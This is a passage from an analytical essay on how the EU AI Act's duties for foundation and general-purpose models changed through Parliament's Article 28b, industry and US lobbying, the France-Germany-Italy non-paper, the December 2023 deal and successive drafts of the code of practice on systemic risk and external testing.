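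An earlier draft of the article, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* of 14 April 2023, required "the involvement of independent experts" both in managing risks and in evaluating the model. The June version changed this to "appropriate methods such as" involving independent experts, which let a company choose another method. In its preamble, the European Parliament explained that expertise was lacking and that methods for third-party audits were still being developed. The draft therefore no longer required external evaluation when the trilogue began. The stated reason was practical, but the change also gave large companies much of what they wanted, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which of the two mattered more.

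#### Data, performance and energy

Lawmakers planned to let providers use "only datasets that are subject to appropriate data governance measures". Providers would have had to examine whether their sources were suitable and whether the data were biased. For a model trained on trillions of words, this would have meant using automated checks and samples.

The model also had to reach "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its life. In AI research, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a model produces a given output, and corrigibility is the degree to which they can correct the model or switch it off. In 2023 no developer could fully explain a large language model's answers, so what the law required would have depended almost entirely on how authorities and standards bodies interpreted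 "appropriate".

Energy was the one area where the text became stricter between April and June. The June text added a duty for providers to follow technical standards for reducing energy use and waste, once those standards existed, and to build models whose energy consumption people could measure and log.

#### Documentation and a public register

Article 28b required "extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use", so that downstream providers could meet their own obligations. Model providers had to keep the documentation for ten years and run a quality management system, meaning written internal procedures for ensuring compliance. Under the preamble, a company that offered its model only as an online service was expected to keep helping its customers for as long as the service ran, unless it gave them enough to comply on their own.

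Registration would have told the public the most. Each provider had to enter its model in an EU database that anyone could search, describing:

- the sources of its training data
- its capabilities and limitations
- the foreseeable risks, including those the provider had not mitigated and why
- the computing power and time that training took
- its benchmark scores and the results of internal and external tests

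Outsiders could have known which models exceeded a given amount of computation and compared what different companies disclosed about the same danger. Under the final Act, by contrast, companies give most of their technical documentation to the authorities on request.

#### Extra duties for generative models

Providers of models for generating text, images, audio or video also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, and build in safeguards against content that breaks EU law. They had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law" as well.

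The copyright duty, as worded, would have been hard to meet. Copyright protects most writing without registration, so a developer that has collected billions of web pages cannot easily separate the protected ones from the rest. The final Act avoids this problem by requiring a summary of all the training content.

#### Fines and protection for small customers

Under Parliament's text, a company that breached Article 28b would have faced a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The Commission had proposed €20 million or 4% for most breaches of the Act. The final Act sets a higher maximum than Parliament's text, at €15 million or 3% for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine rose from €2 billion to €3 billion.

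Parliament also tried to protect small companies from their suppliers. Under Article 28a, a large company could not enforce unfair contract terms it had imposed on a start-up for components of a high-risk system. A model's provider could not use a contract to pass its fines on to customers. The article on reviewing the law addressed competitiveness by requiring the Commission to report every two years on AI investment in the EU and on how the European AI sector compared with its foreign rivals. Parliament wanted to measure the law's economic effects once it applied, and did not exempt anyone in advance on economic grounds.

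### Duties that disappeared before the vote

The April draft also required providers to report serious incidents to national authorities without undue delay. Lawmakers had removed this duty from the article by June, but negotiators restored it in the final Act only for providers of the most capable models.

The article also no longer included "know your business customer" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks. A provider would have collected identification from each downstream provider, along with a promise to use the model lawfully. It would then have checked random samples of how customers used the model, which for OpenAI and its competitors would have meant monitoring thousands of businesses.

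Under the same draft, the planned AI Office would decide how much computing counted as a "large training run" and keep a record of such runs. Crossing that line brought no extra duties, but it was an early form of the compute threshold.

### What companies and Washington asked for

OpenAI lobbied members of Parliament while they were drafting these duties. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the company had demonstrated what ChatGPT could do, assured her it was doing all it could for safety, and asked for "flexibility". She also met members of Microsoft's ethics team, who wanted voluntary commitments.

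In May 2023 Sam Altman took OpenAI's case to Brussels and several national capitals, and during the tour he briefly threatened to pull the company out of the EU. Parliament still adopted Article 28b a few weeks later. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took a softer approach and agreed with Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, to work on a voluntary pact for the period before the Act applied.

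Companies sent member states more specific position papers that summer and autumn. In early September Google wrote that the law should cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Providers would have had obligations only if their model met both conditions. The law might not have covered a very powerful model that criminals used for hacking, because the Act does not list crime as a high-risk use.

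Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's, which it thought would class many harmless systems as high-risk. But it wanted to delete the references to independent experts and exempt foundation models "not placed on the market". That wording could have exempted both laboratory prototypes and a model that a company runs inside its own search engine but never sells separately. Article 28b deliberately covered models built into a provider's own products.

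Meta sent governments a 134-page document in the trilogue negotiators' format, with the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's texts side by side. For dozens of articles and sub-articles, the fourth column, where negotiators would put the agreed wording, contained "Meta's suggestion" and the company's reasons. An official short of time could copy the wording into a draft, and few campaign groups could afford to produce anything similar.

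The US government sent a non-paper with suggested edits in August 2023, after an earlier one aimed at the Council's position. Politico reported that it recommended that the experts who check foundation models "need only be 'sufficiently' independent". This might have let consultants with other contracts from the same company do the checks, or perhaps a separate team of the company's own staff. The US government and Microsoft were both trying to weaken a clause that had already become optional. They still had reason to do so, because regulators and standards bodies tend to come to expect a method that is named in a law.

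### Competitiveness or workability?

Claims that the duties would leave Europe behind came mostly from Europeans: O, the 150 signatories of the open letter, and the French government, which called Parliament's text too stringent. The American companies mostly argued about whether providers could sensibly carry out the duties. Microsoft called the copyright summary "disproportionate and burdensome", Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta said the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". Corporate Europe Observatory selected these quotations, so the companies may also have written about competitiveness, though Google could not plausibly have argued against the rules on the grounds that they would help American companies overtake European ones.

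Lawmakers can fix an unworkable duty by rewriting it, as they later did with the copyright summary. When a duty is workable but too expensive for European challengers, the obvious remedy is to exempt small companies or small models. Parliament's changes between April and June seem to respond to complaints about workability. Parliament made outside experts optional and dropped the customer checks, but it did not exempt small developers of foundation models from Article 28b.

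The law firm Fieldfisher described the documentation obligations as "extremely extensive" in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, researchers at Stanford University compared existing models with Parliament's requirements and found that providers largely did not comply. The main failing was that companies rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing power and deployment. Developers know how much computing power they used and could publish the figure, so the study is better evidence that the law would have forced companies to change than that they were unable to change.

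Some requests had little to do with sovereignty or competitiveness. Microsoft wanted to limit the duty to disclose the use of AI to images, audio and video, and Google wanted to limit it to deepfakes. Both companies were building text-generating AI into their search engines, and either limit would have spared them from labelling it. A notice that a user is talking to a chatbot is easy to add and costs almost nothing.

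The table lists the duties as Parliament adopted them, with the specific changes that Corporate Europe Observatory and Politico reported. Google's proposal to cover only the most capable models in high-risk uses would have narrowed every duty listed, and Meta's counter-draft may have proposed changes to more of them than the table shows.

| Duty | What Article 28b required | Models covered | Reported requests for change |
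|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks; document the rest | All foundation models | – |
| Independent experts | Named as one suitable method, not compulsory | All | Microsoft: delete; US government: "sufficiently" independent is enough |
| Data governance | Use only datasets checked for suitability and bias | All | – |
| Performance and security | Reach "appropriate levels" of six qualities, with extensive testing | All | – |
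| Energy | Follow standards once published; make consumption measurable | All | Microsoft: cover energy efficiency, not environmental impact; Google and Meta also objected |
| Documentation | Give downstream providers documentation and instructions; keep records for ten years | All | – |
| Quality management | Set up a system to ensure and document compliance | All | – |
| Registration | Publish data sources, risks, computing power and test results in an EU database | All | – |
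| Telling users | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Generative models | Microsoft: images, audio and video only; Google: deepfakes only |
| Unlawful content | Build in adequate safeguards | Generative models | – |
| Copyright | Publish a summary of the protected training data used | Generative models | Microsoft and Google: delete; Meta: wrong law for copyright |

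## How did France, Germany and Italy change the deal of December 2023?

France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace Parliament's binding duties with codes of conduct. The deal of December 2023 kept a few binding duties for every model and heavier ones for the most powerful. But in the weeks after the three governments objected, negotiators dropped compulsory audits, a public register and safety testing for ordinary models, and left much of the detail to a code of practice. Parliament had already agreed in October to concentrate the rules on the most powerful models, so the three governments caused only part of the difference between its text and the final Act.

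### The October plan

The trilogue began on 14 June 2023, the day of Parliament's vote, but negotiators spent the first three rounds mainly on other parts of the law. For the fourth round, on 24 October, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed three tiers, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023):

- Providers of all foundation models would document them, run benchmark tests and carry out internal red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing.
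- Providers of "very capable" models, identified by training compute, would also have to accept red-teaming by outsiders.
- Extra rules would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of business or private users.

The presidency of the Council of the European Union said in its note to governments of 17 October that the new AI Office would vet independent testers and keep a register of them. Their role would resemble that of "trusted flaggers", who have a special role in reporting illegal content under EU law on online platforms. Independent experts would also help with audits, and the Office could suspend a model as a last resort. Levies on the largest providers might pay for the Office's staff.

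The plan was meant to go easy on start-ups, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Gulf News. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would be in the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The law firm Taylor Wessing reported that Parliament's negotiators accepted the tiers on 24 October, giving up the idea of one set of duties for all foundation models.

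In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the planned tiers, Microsoft asked governments to regulate only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory considers this proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the plan, which seems right. The information would not have been hard to get, because Spain had been consulting all the governments about possible compromises since 4 October.

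Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) was more hostile. Google asked negotiators to imagine two models trained with the same amount of computation. One developer checks the data for bias and tests the model continuously, and the other does neither, so the models would not be equally safe. Google wanted any extra tier to depend on measured performance rather than computation, with the details left to a code of practice that the Commission would write with industry and AI experts.

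The example shows that compute does not measure safety. But the threshold only selects the models that need testing, and a carefully built model can need testing too. Google's alternative also depended on benchmarks that, as the company acknowledged, nobody had yet agreed on.

Google had better arguments against compulsory external testing. There were no settled standards for how much access testers should have, qualified people were scarce, and the same testers might see the secrets of several competitors. Spain's register of vetted testers would have dealt with some of these problems, but not the shortage of qualified people.

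Aleph Alpha took a surprisingly moderate position. In a joint statement with the European AI Forum and two other companies on 24 October, it said it was "not opposed" to tiers but rejected the compute test, claiming that computation had no correlation with capability. That was an overstatement, and even Google accepted that the two were associated when a model's design and data stayed the same.

The signatories proposed different rules for open and closed models. Developers who published a model and its risk documentation would have only basic duties. Closed models would need regular red-teaming by vetted outsiders before release and independent audits afterwards. Germany's best-known AI start-up thus publicly backed stricter external testing of closed models than the EU adopted six weeks later.

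### The November revolt

On 5 November Spain turned the plan into a draft law that would require providers of the most powerful models to register them in a public database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. On 9 November, in the Council's working party on telecommunications, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting on 10 November because Spain no longer had a clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reported that Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, said afterwards that on that day he would have put the chance of the Act passing at "maybe 0% or 10%".

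The governments had never formally adopted Spain's plan, although many accounts call the break with it a U-turn. In its October note, Spain had asked them only for "early feedback". The Council's agreed position was still that of December 2022, which covered general-purpose systems but had no separate rules for the models inside them.

Spain could not outvote France, Germany and Italy if one more government joined them. The Council adopts such laws by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Four governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a law, and the three had about 47% between them.

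The start-ups had already been lobbying. In the summer Cédric O had helped launch the open letter from about 150 companies, warning that the duties would be too expensive. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels around the same time and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*. The group also says that President Emmanuel Macron listens to O. Sources told Foo, a Reuters reporter, that Mistral and Aleph Alpha were each lobbying their own government. Aleph Alpha may have asked for more in private than it did in its public statement in October.

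### "Mandatory self-regulation"

On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated their non-paper, Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It runs to about two pages, and its reasoning goes as follows:

1. The EU wants to be at the forefront of AI, so its rules should allow European companies to emerge and compete.
2. The AI Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such.
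3. This is right because the risks lie in the applications.
4. Binding rules should therefore cover general-purpose AI systems, which people can use for specific purposes, and not the models underneath.
5. Rules for models would be "un-tested", so developers should follow codes of conduct for now, based on principles that the G7 countries had agreed.

The mandatory element was the model card, a document that describes a model's workings, abilities and limits. Each developer's card would include information such as the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report developers who broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first. After an observation period, the EU could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the problem, but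 only after an impact assessment. The governments did not say how long this period would last.

The third step is the weak one. The governments themselves wanted the codes to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", which makes little sense if all the risk lies in applications. They also opposed two tiers for models without giving a separate reason. This was odd for any government that wanted to help Mistral catch up, because two tiers would have put the heaviest duties mainly on American companies.

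The fifth step is a good argument. In 2023 there was no accepted way to test, for example, how useful a model would be to someone building a biological weapon, and a duty to use "state of the art" methods means little when few methods exist. The final Act did not solve this problem either, because it left the methods to a code of practice that experts did not finish until July 2025. Defenders of the non-paper can also point out that Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* treated the model cards as documents for publication. If that reading is right, the public would have learned more about an ordinary model's security tests than it does under the Act.

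Critics had the stronger argument about who would bear the costs. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis objected that the proposal would move the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to the thousands of small firms and public agencies that use their models. A hospital that adapts a language model has to comply with the rules for its own system, but under a voluntary code it would have no guarantee that the developer would provide the information it needs. Bareis also asked how a rule could be mandatory with nobody to enforce it. The proposed governance body partly answers that objection, but without sanctions it could do little more than publicise violations.

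### Parliament refuses

*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (Euractiv, 2023) quotes a Parliament official who called the non-paper "a declaration of war". Parliament would not accept a law that left out the most powerful AI while smaller companies carried the burden.

Some members of Parliament had looked for a way to break the deadlock. Brando Benifei said on 15 November that negotiators could perhaps leave foundation models to a future AI body and to implementing acts, though Parliament did not want this. This would have postponed the decision, much as the Council had done a year earlier.

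On 19 November, the Commission offered a compromise that replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and required model cards from all providers. Models with systemic risk, initially identified by compute, would have extra duties. Codes of practice would explain how to comply. The text did not mention sanctions. Taylor Wessing judged that the compromise kept the tiers but made the rules much weaker.

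By 27 November Parliament was willing to accept a code, but it wanted the law to set some basic duties for all models. It also wanted binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental standards for models with systemic risk. Spain replied that it would not go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The next day Spain sent governments a draft that went further than this. The presidency of the Council of the European Union assured them that it contained "only very limited obligations", but several of these were legally binding. Every provider would have to evaluate its model, keep documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The draft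 also restored fines, at a percentage still to be agreed, but the Commission could not impose them until a year after it had adopted the necessary implementing acts. It no longer included the audits and registration duty from early November.

### The deal

The final trilogue started on 6 December. A leaked draft from that day, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), is very close to the Act's final rules on models. It differs from Spain's draft of 28 November in four important ways:

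- The compute threshold fell from 10^26 operations to 10^25, which brought in more models.
- Only providers of models with systemic risk still had to evaluate them, but these providers now had to do adversarial testing too.
- Following an approved code no longer gave a company a presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards would do that.
- Open-source models below the top tier became exempt from most duties.

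Parliament got stricter rules for the top tier of models, and developers of smaller models were freed from most of their remaining obligations. Negotiators had agreed provisional terms on models by early on 7 December, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. They then argued over police use of AI and reached the overall deal on the night of 8 to 9 December. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that Parliament influenced the substance of the rules and the Council influenced their structure, with elements taken from EU laws on large online platforms.

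### France holds out

National governments still had to approve the deal. Bertuzzi (2024) reported for Euractiv that France, Germany and Italy received it coldly and tried to influence the preamble, since negotiators had already settled the articles. Belgium took over the presidency in January and refused to reopen the text. France then tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and to find enough allies to win concessions or block the law.

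Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, had opposed the text, but the other coalition parties supported it and he gave way in the last week of January. Italy held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, and wanted to avoid a dispute. The French government was divided. The economy ministry disliked the deal, but the culture ministry wanted to protect authors and artists, and the interior ministry was happy with the exceptions for police.

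Ambassadors approved the Act unanimously on 2 February 2024. Robert Habeck's ministry, the BMWK (2024), welcomed it as the world's first comprehensive AI framework.

Reuters reported that France had agreed after "securing strict conditions", but these look more like requests for the future. France wanted the Act's implementation to leave room for competitive European models and protect trade secrets, and the EU to reassess the threshold for systemic risk. Bertuzzi described no change to the articles in return for France's vote. ANSA's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024) reported that France had postponed its doubts to the implementation phase, which included writing the code.

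### Parliament's text and the final Act compared

The table compares Parliament's Article 28b with the non-paper and the final Act. "Top tier" means models with systemic risk.

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | All models, many kinds of risk | No binding duty | Top tier, systemic risks only | Weakened for most models; survived for the top tier |
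| Testing | All models | Model card reports results | Top tier, including adversarial testing | Weakened for most models; survived for the top tier |
| Independent experts | Optional | Not mentioned | Optional for providers; the Commission can appoint its own | Survived as an option; partly shifted to the Commission |
| Training data | Use only vetted datasets | Not mentioned | Describe sources, selection and bias checks | Weakened |
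| Cybersecurity | All models | Left to codes | Top tier | Weakened for most models; survived for the top tier |
| Energy | Follow standards, make use measurable | Not mentioned | State energy use in the documentation | Weakened |
| Documentation | All models | Model card for all models | All models except open-source ones below the top tier | Survived for most models |
| Public register | All models | None | Commission list of top-tier models | Weakened |
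| Copyright | Summary of protected data, generative models | Not mentioned | Summary of all training content, plus a copyright policy, all models | Survived and became broader |
| Serious incidents | No duty | No duty | Top tier must report them | New duty |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover | None at first | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Survived and rose |

The final Act is in some ways stricter than Parliament's text for the top tier. Those providers must do adversarial testing and report serious incidents, and they face higher fines. The Act dropped other providers' duties to manage risks and test their models, leaving mostly paperwork. A provider below the threshold must document how it tested its model, but Article 53 does not require it to test for anything in particular.

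The copyright duties, by contrast, became broader during the same weeks, although Google and Microsoft had asked governments to delete the training-data summary requirement and six technology associations complained about copyright again in late November. The French culture ministry's position may help explain this, since a government that defended authors could hardly join Google in opposing the summary.

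The clearest loss of the autumn was the requirement for external testing. Parliament had made outside experts optional in June. Spain's October plan would have made them compulsory for the top tier, and its draft of 5 November still included audits. The draft of 28 November included neither, and the leaked text of 6 December mentions "internal and/or external" adversarial testing only in an annex on documentation. The timing suggests that the requirement was dropped because the three governments objected to the rules, even though their non-paper did not mention outside testers. However, Google had argued against the requirement three weeks before they objected, and Spain may have dropped it partly for Google's reasons.

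The governments also got part of the period without sanctions that they had requested in the non-paper. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2026. This period had a fixed end and did not depend on an impact assessment, unlike the observation period the governments had wanted.

### What moved into the code

Under the December text, the code should identify the types and sources of systemic risk and set out how providers assess and manage those risks. The AI Office could invite providers to help write the code, while civil society groups could "support the process".

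The code is the non-paper's most lasting effect on the Act, though Google had also asked for one in October. The non-paper proposed a code instead of binding duties, but the Act's duties bind a company whether or not it follows the code. The December text also let the Commission write its own rules if the code was late or inadequate, so companies could not avoid them by delaying the drafting.

### The 10^25 line and European models

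No known European model of 2023 reached the threshold for the top tier. Mistral had published one model, which had 7 billion parameters and was far too small to qualify. The basic duties would still have applied to it, since the December draft suggested that a model with at least a billion parameters could count as general-purpose.

Mistral wanted to compete with OpenAI, so it was going to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations eventually, which explains why France was still asking to reassess the threshold in February 2024. If a training run of that size cost roughly $10 million, as Jack Clark later estimated, Mistral could have paid for several with its first €105 million. It crossed the threshold in 2024 with Mistral Large 2.

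The 10^26 figure in Spain's draft of 28 November would have suited Mistral much better. President Joe Biden had used the same figure a month earlier in an executive order requiring American developers to report on their largest models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, so even that model would have fallen below the compute threshold. Mistral's current flagship, Large 4, would probably be well below it too.

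But Spain's draft had a second test, which presumed that a model had a significant impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU had access to it. The draft did not make clear whether a model had to meet both tests or only one. If one was enough, a small but popular model could have been placed in the top tier. Negotiators later moved the number of business users to a list of criteria for the Commission to consider, which was safer for a start-up with many customers.

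### The open-source exemption

Parliament's Article 28b had applied in full to open-source models. In November, Spain went further and proposed abolishing the exemptions for open-source AI, as Mangin reported in *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. But by 28 November Spain was asking governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk, and the December text included one.

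Mistral benefited directly because it had published its first model under a free licence, which would have exempted that model from the documentation duties. Meta gained less because its Llama licence required very large companies to ask for separate permission, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not accept such licences as free.

The exemption is defensible even without considering European companies, because anyone can download and examine an open model, which makes some of the documentation less necessary. But outsiders cannot work out from the weights what data the developer used, and a published model can be more dangerous than a closed one because users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take it back. Negotiators dealt with both problems reasonably well by still requiring a training-data summary for all models and giving open models in the top tier no exemption.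 The European AI Forum had wanted a more generous rule that would have required little beyond documentation and internal tests from developers of even the most powerful open models.

### Industrial policy, lobbying, principle or haste?

Industrial policy explains the French position best. France argued openly that strict rules would hurt companies like Mistral, and it kept opposing them after its allies had stopped. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and dropped its opposition easily. The main problem with this explanation is that the October plan already spared the start-ups' existing models from its strictest duties. France must have been protecting models it hoped Mistral would build, or it did not trust that the threshold would stay the same.

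Corporate Europe Observatory blames American lobbying for the "dramatic turnaround". It counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, 84 of them with industry. Those figures show who had access to the Commission, but the turnaround happened in Paris, Berlin and Rome. The companies' papers also match the non-paper only in part. Microsoft wanted the law to focus on the most capable models, whereas the three governments opposed a separate tier for them. Google preferred regulating uses and writing codes, which is much closer to the non-paper. But France had its own reasons to hold those views, and similar wording does not show that it got them from Google.

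The doubts about regulating a technology rather than its uses were probably sincere, at least in Germany. The Council had preferred since 2022 to regulate systems, and in September 2023 the German industry paper *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023) asked lawmakers to regulate uses with little administrative burden. DIGITALEUROPE (2023) and the associations behind a joint letter that BSA (2023) published in late November objected to categories such as "high-impact" models, which DIGITALEUROPE said nobody could measure. The principle of regulating uses gave the three governments an argument that did not appear to favour two start-ups. It does not explain why France later cared about the exact threshold, because a government that objected to regulating models on principle should have objected to any threshold.

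Both sides settled because time was short. Spain's presidency ended on 31 December and the European elections were due in June 2024, so another failed round of talks could have meant no law. Parliament accepted lighter duties for most models to keep binding ones for the top tier, and the three governments accepted those binding duties to get a law at all. By January the deadline worked against France, because Belgium could offer the other governments a choice between the text as it stood and the risk of no AI Act. France found too few of them willing to take that risk.

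## How did the safety duties change from draft to draft of the code of practice?

Between the second draft of the code of practice and the final version, the duties on outside testing and incident reporting became stricter, while those on discrimination, whistleblowers, publication and security became looser. Companies got several of the changes they had asked for. But external evaluation, which the December 2023 deal had left optional in the AI Act, returned as a requirement in the code, and the final version makes it harder to avoid than the second draft did.

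### Nine authors and four texts

The Commission appointed nine independent experts to write the part of the code on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Three of them chaired the work: Matthias Samwald on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, on governance. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The chairs submitted the final text on 10 July. They received 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. They also met companies that develop models in separate workshops.

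The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained 19 safety commitments, each with more detailed measures. Many measures also had key performance indicators, often percentages that a company should reach. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 safety commitments and no indicators. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), has ten safety commitments. The count is a poor measure of strictness because the chairs merged commitments and moved some duties into appendices. For example, external evaluation no longer has its own commitment, but an appendix still requires it.

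### The list of risks

The list of systemic risks determines how much work a company has to do. Under the final text, for each risk it identifies as systemic, the company must describe how the harm could come about, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide what level of risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators must also test the model for that risk, unless an exception applies.

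The first draft listed six risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, complained that the draft dealt with discrimination last and too narrowly. It also objected that the draft omitted invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content, despite clear evidence that models could produce such harms.

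The second draft reduced the six risks to five by making automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight". It also added a second list of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy, child sexual abuse material, infrastructure failures and environmental harm. This partly met CDT's objection, but the duty was unclear because signatories "commit to considering" these risks in one passage and are only "invited" to draw on them in another.

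The chairs said they had chosen the five risks by looking for ones that could spread quickly, set off further harms, be hard to reverse, or let a few people cause great damage. They also considered whether international bodies recognised the risk, whether a model's developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. The AI Office warned in the same draft that the list might move to its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for companies that did not sign the code.

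The final text lists four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

Manipulation stayed on the list, but the chairs defined it more narrowly. The first draft included loss of trust in the media and "oversimplification of knowledge", according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or important decision-makers. A company would struggle to measure how much one model has oversimplified knowledge, but it can at least design a test for whether its model is unusually persuasive.

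### What happened to "large-scale, illegal discrimination"

The second draft's definition of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" mentioned high-stakes automated decisions and the transfer of discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems. It excluded deliberate misuse and lawful expression. The definition closely fits a case in which hundreds of recruitment firms build software on the same language model, and the model tends to rank applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. The model's provider would have had to test for the problem, decide what level was unacceptable and reduce it.

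Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to be treated as an optional risk. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that they used identical wording in confidential papers to member states. The third draft made this change by moving discrimination to "other types of risk for potential consideration", so a company had to deal with it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

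The chairs argued that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including data-protection law and the rules for online platforms. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quoted this explanation and replied that existing laws did not cover the risks to fundamental rights that come from the models themselves.

CDT had the better argument about the recruitment example. The Act regulates recruitment software as high-risk, but the firm that sells the software is a downstream provider and can do little about bias in the model. The chairs' reason has also weakened since March 2025, because the AI omnibus postponed the Act's duties for such software to December 2027. Data-protection and anti-discrimination laws already apply, though mostly to the firms that use the model.

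The chairs had a better legal argument: the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and small models discriminate too. But CDT cited research on a dialect spoken in the United States, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. If greater capability makes some forms of bias worse or harder to notice, those forms could meet the Act's definition.

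The final text goes a little further than the third draft by including non-discrimination among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they list possible systemic risks. Each signatory then checks the risks on its list against the Act's definition. It can conclude that discrimination does not qualify, but it has to describe to the AI Office how it identified its risks.

Discrimination also remains in less prominent parts of the final text. Providers must consider "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of other systemic risks, and the definition of manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. If a model contributes to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the provider has 15 days to report it. The recruitment model's provider may therefore have to report illegal discrimination even though it did not have to test for it beforehand.

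The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated or worked from the same draft, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The companies asked for a specific change and the chairs made it in the next draft, which fits the lobbying explanation. But the AI Office had already said the list might change, and the Act's definition gave the chairs an independent reason to make the change. The companies probably contributed, if only by making sure governments raised the same objection.

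### External evaluation

The first draft included a commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The testers could come from the AI Office or other organisations. Some respondents wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Companies told the chairs that there were too few qualified testers and that compulsory testing could turn into a system of approval before release.

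The chairs compromised in the second draft. A company needed outside assessors for a given risk in only two situations:

- It could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

A company with a large safety team could therefore avoid outside assessment by arguing that its new model resembled an old one. The company made that judgement itself but had to explain it to the AI Office. If it needed an assessor and could not find one after a good-faith search, it could rely on its own staff. The chairs also reassured companies that they could release a model even if they disagreed with an assessor's recommendations.

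The third draft reversed the default, so companies committed to obtaining independent external assessments before release unless they could deem the model sufficiently safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the draft as a whole, saying its safeguards were "considerably diluted from the first draft". But it welcomed the change to external assessment because companies would find it harder to exclude themselves from it.

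Samwald and colleagues kept that approach in the final text and made the exceptions more precise. A company can skip external evaluation for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than the reference model, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
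3. There is no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and no other good reason to think that the risk has grown.

If a new model is much better at biology than its predecessor but no more persuasive, outside evaluators would have to test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, but the company might be able to skip external tests for manipulation. The second exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

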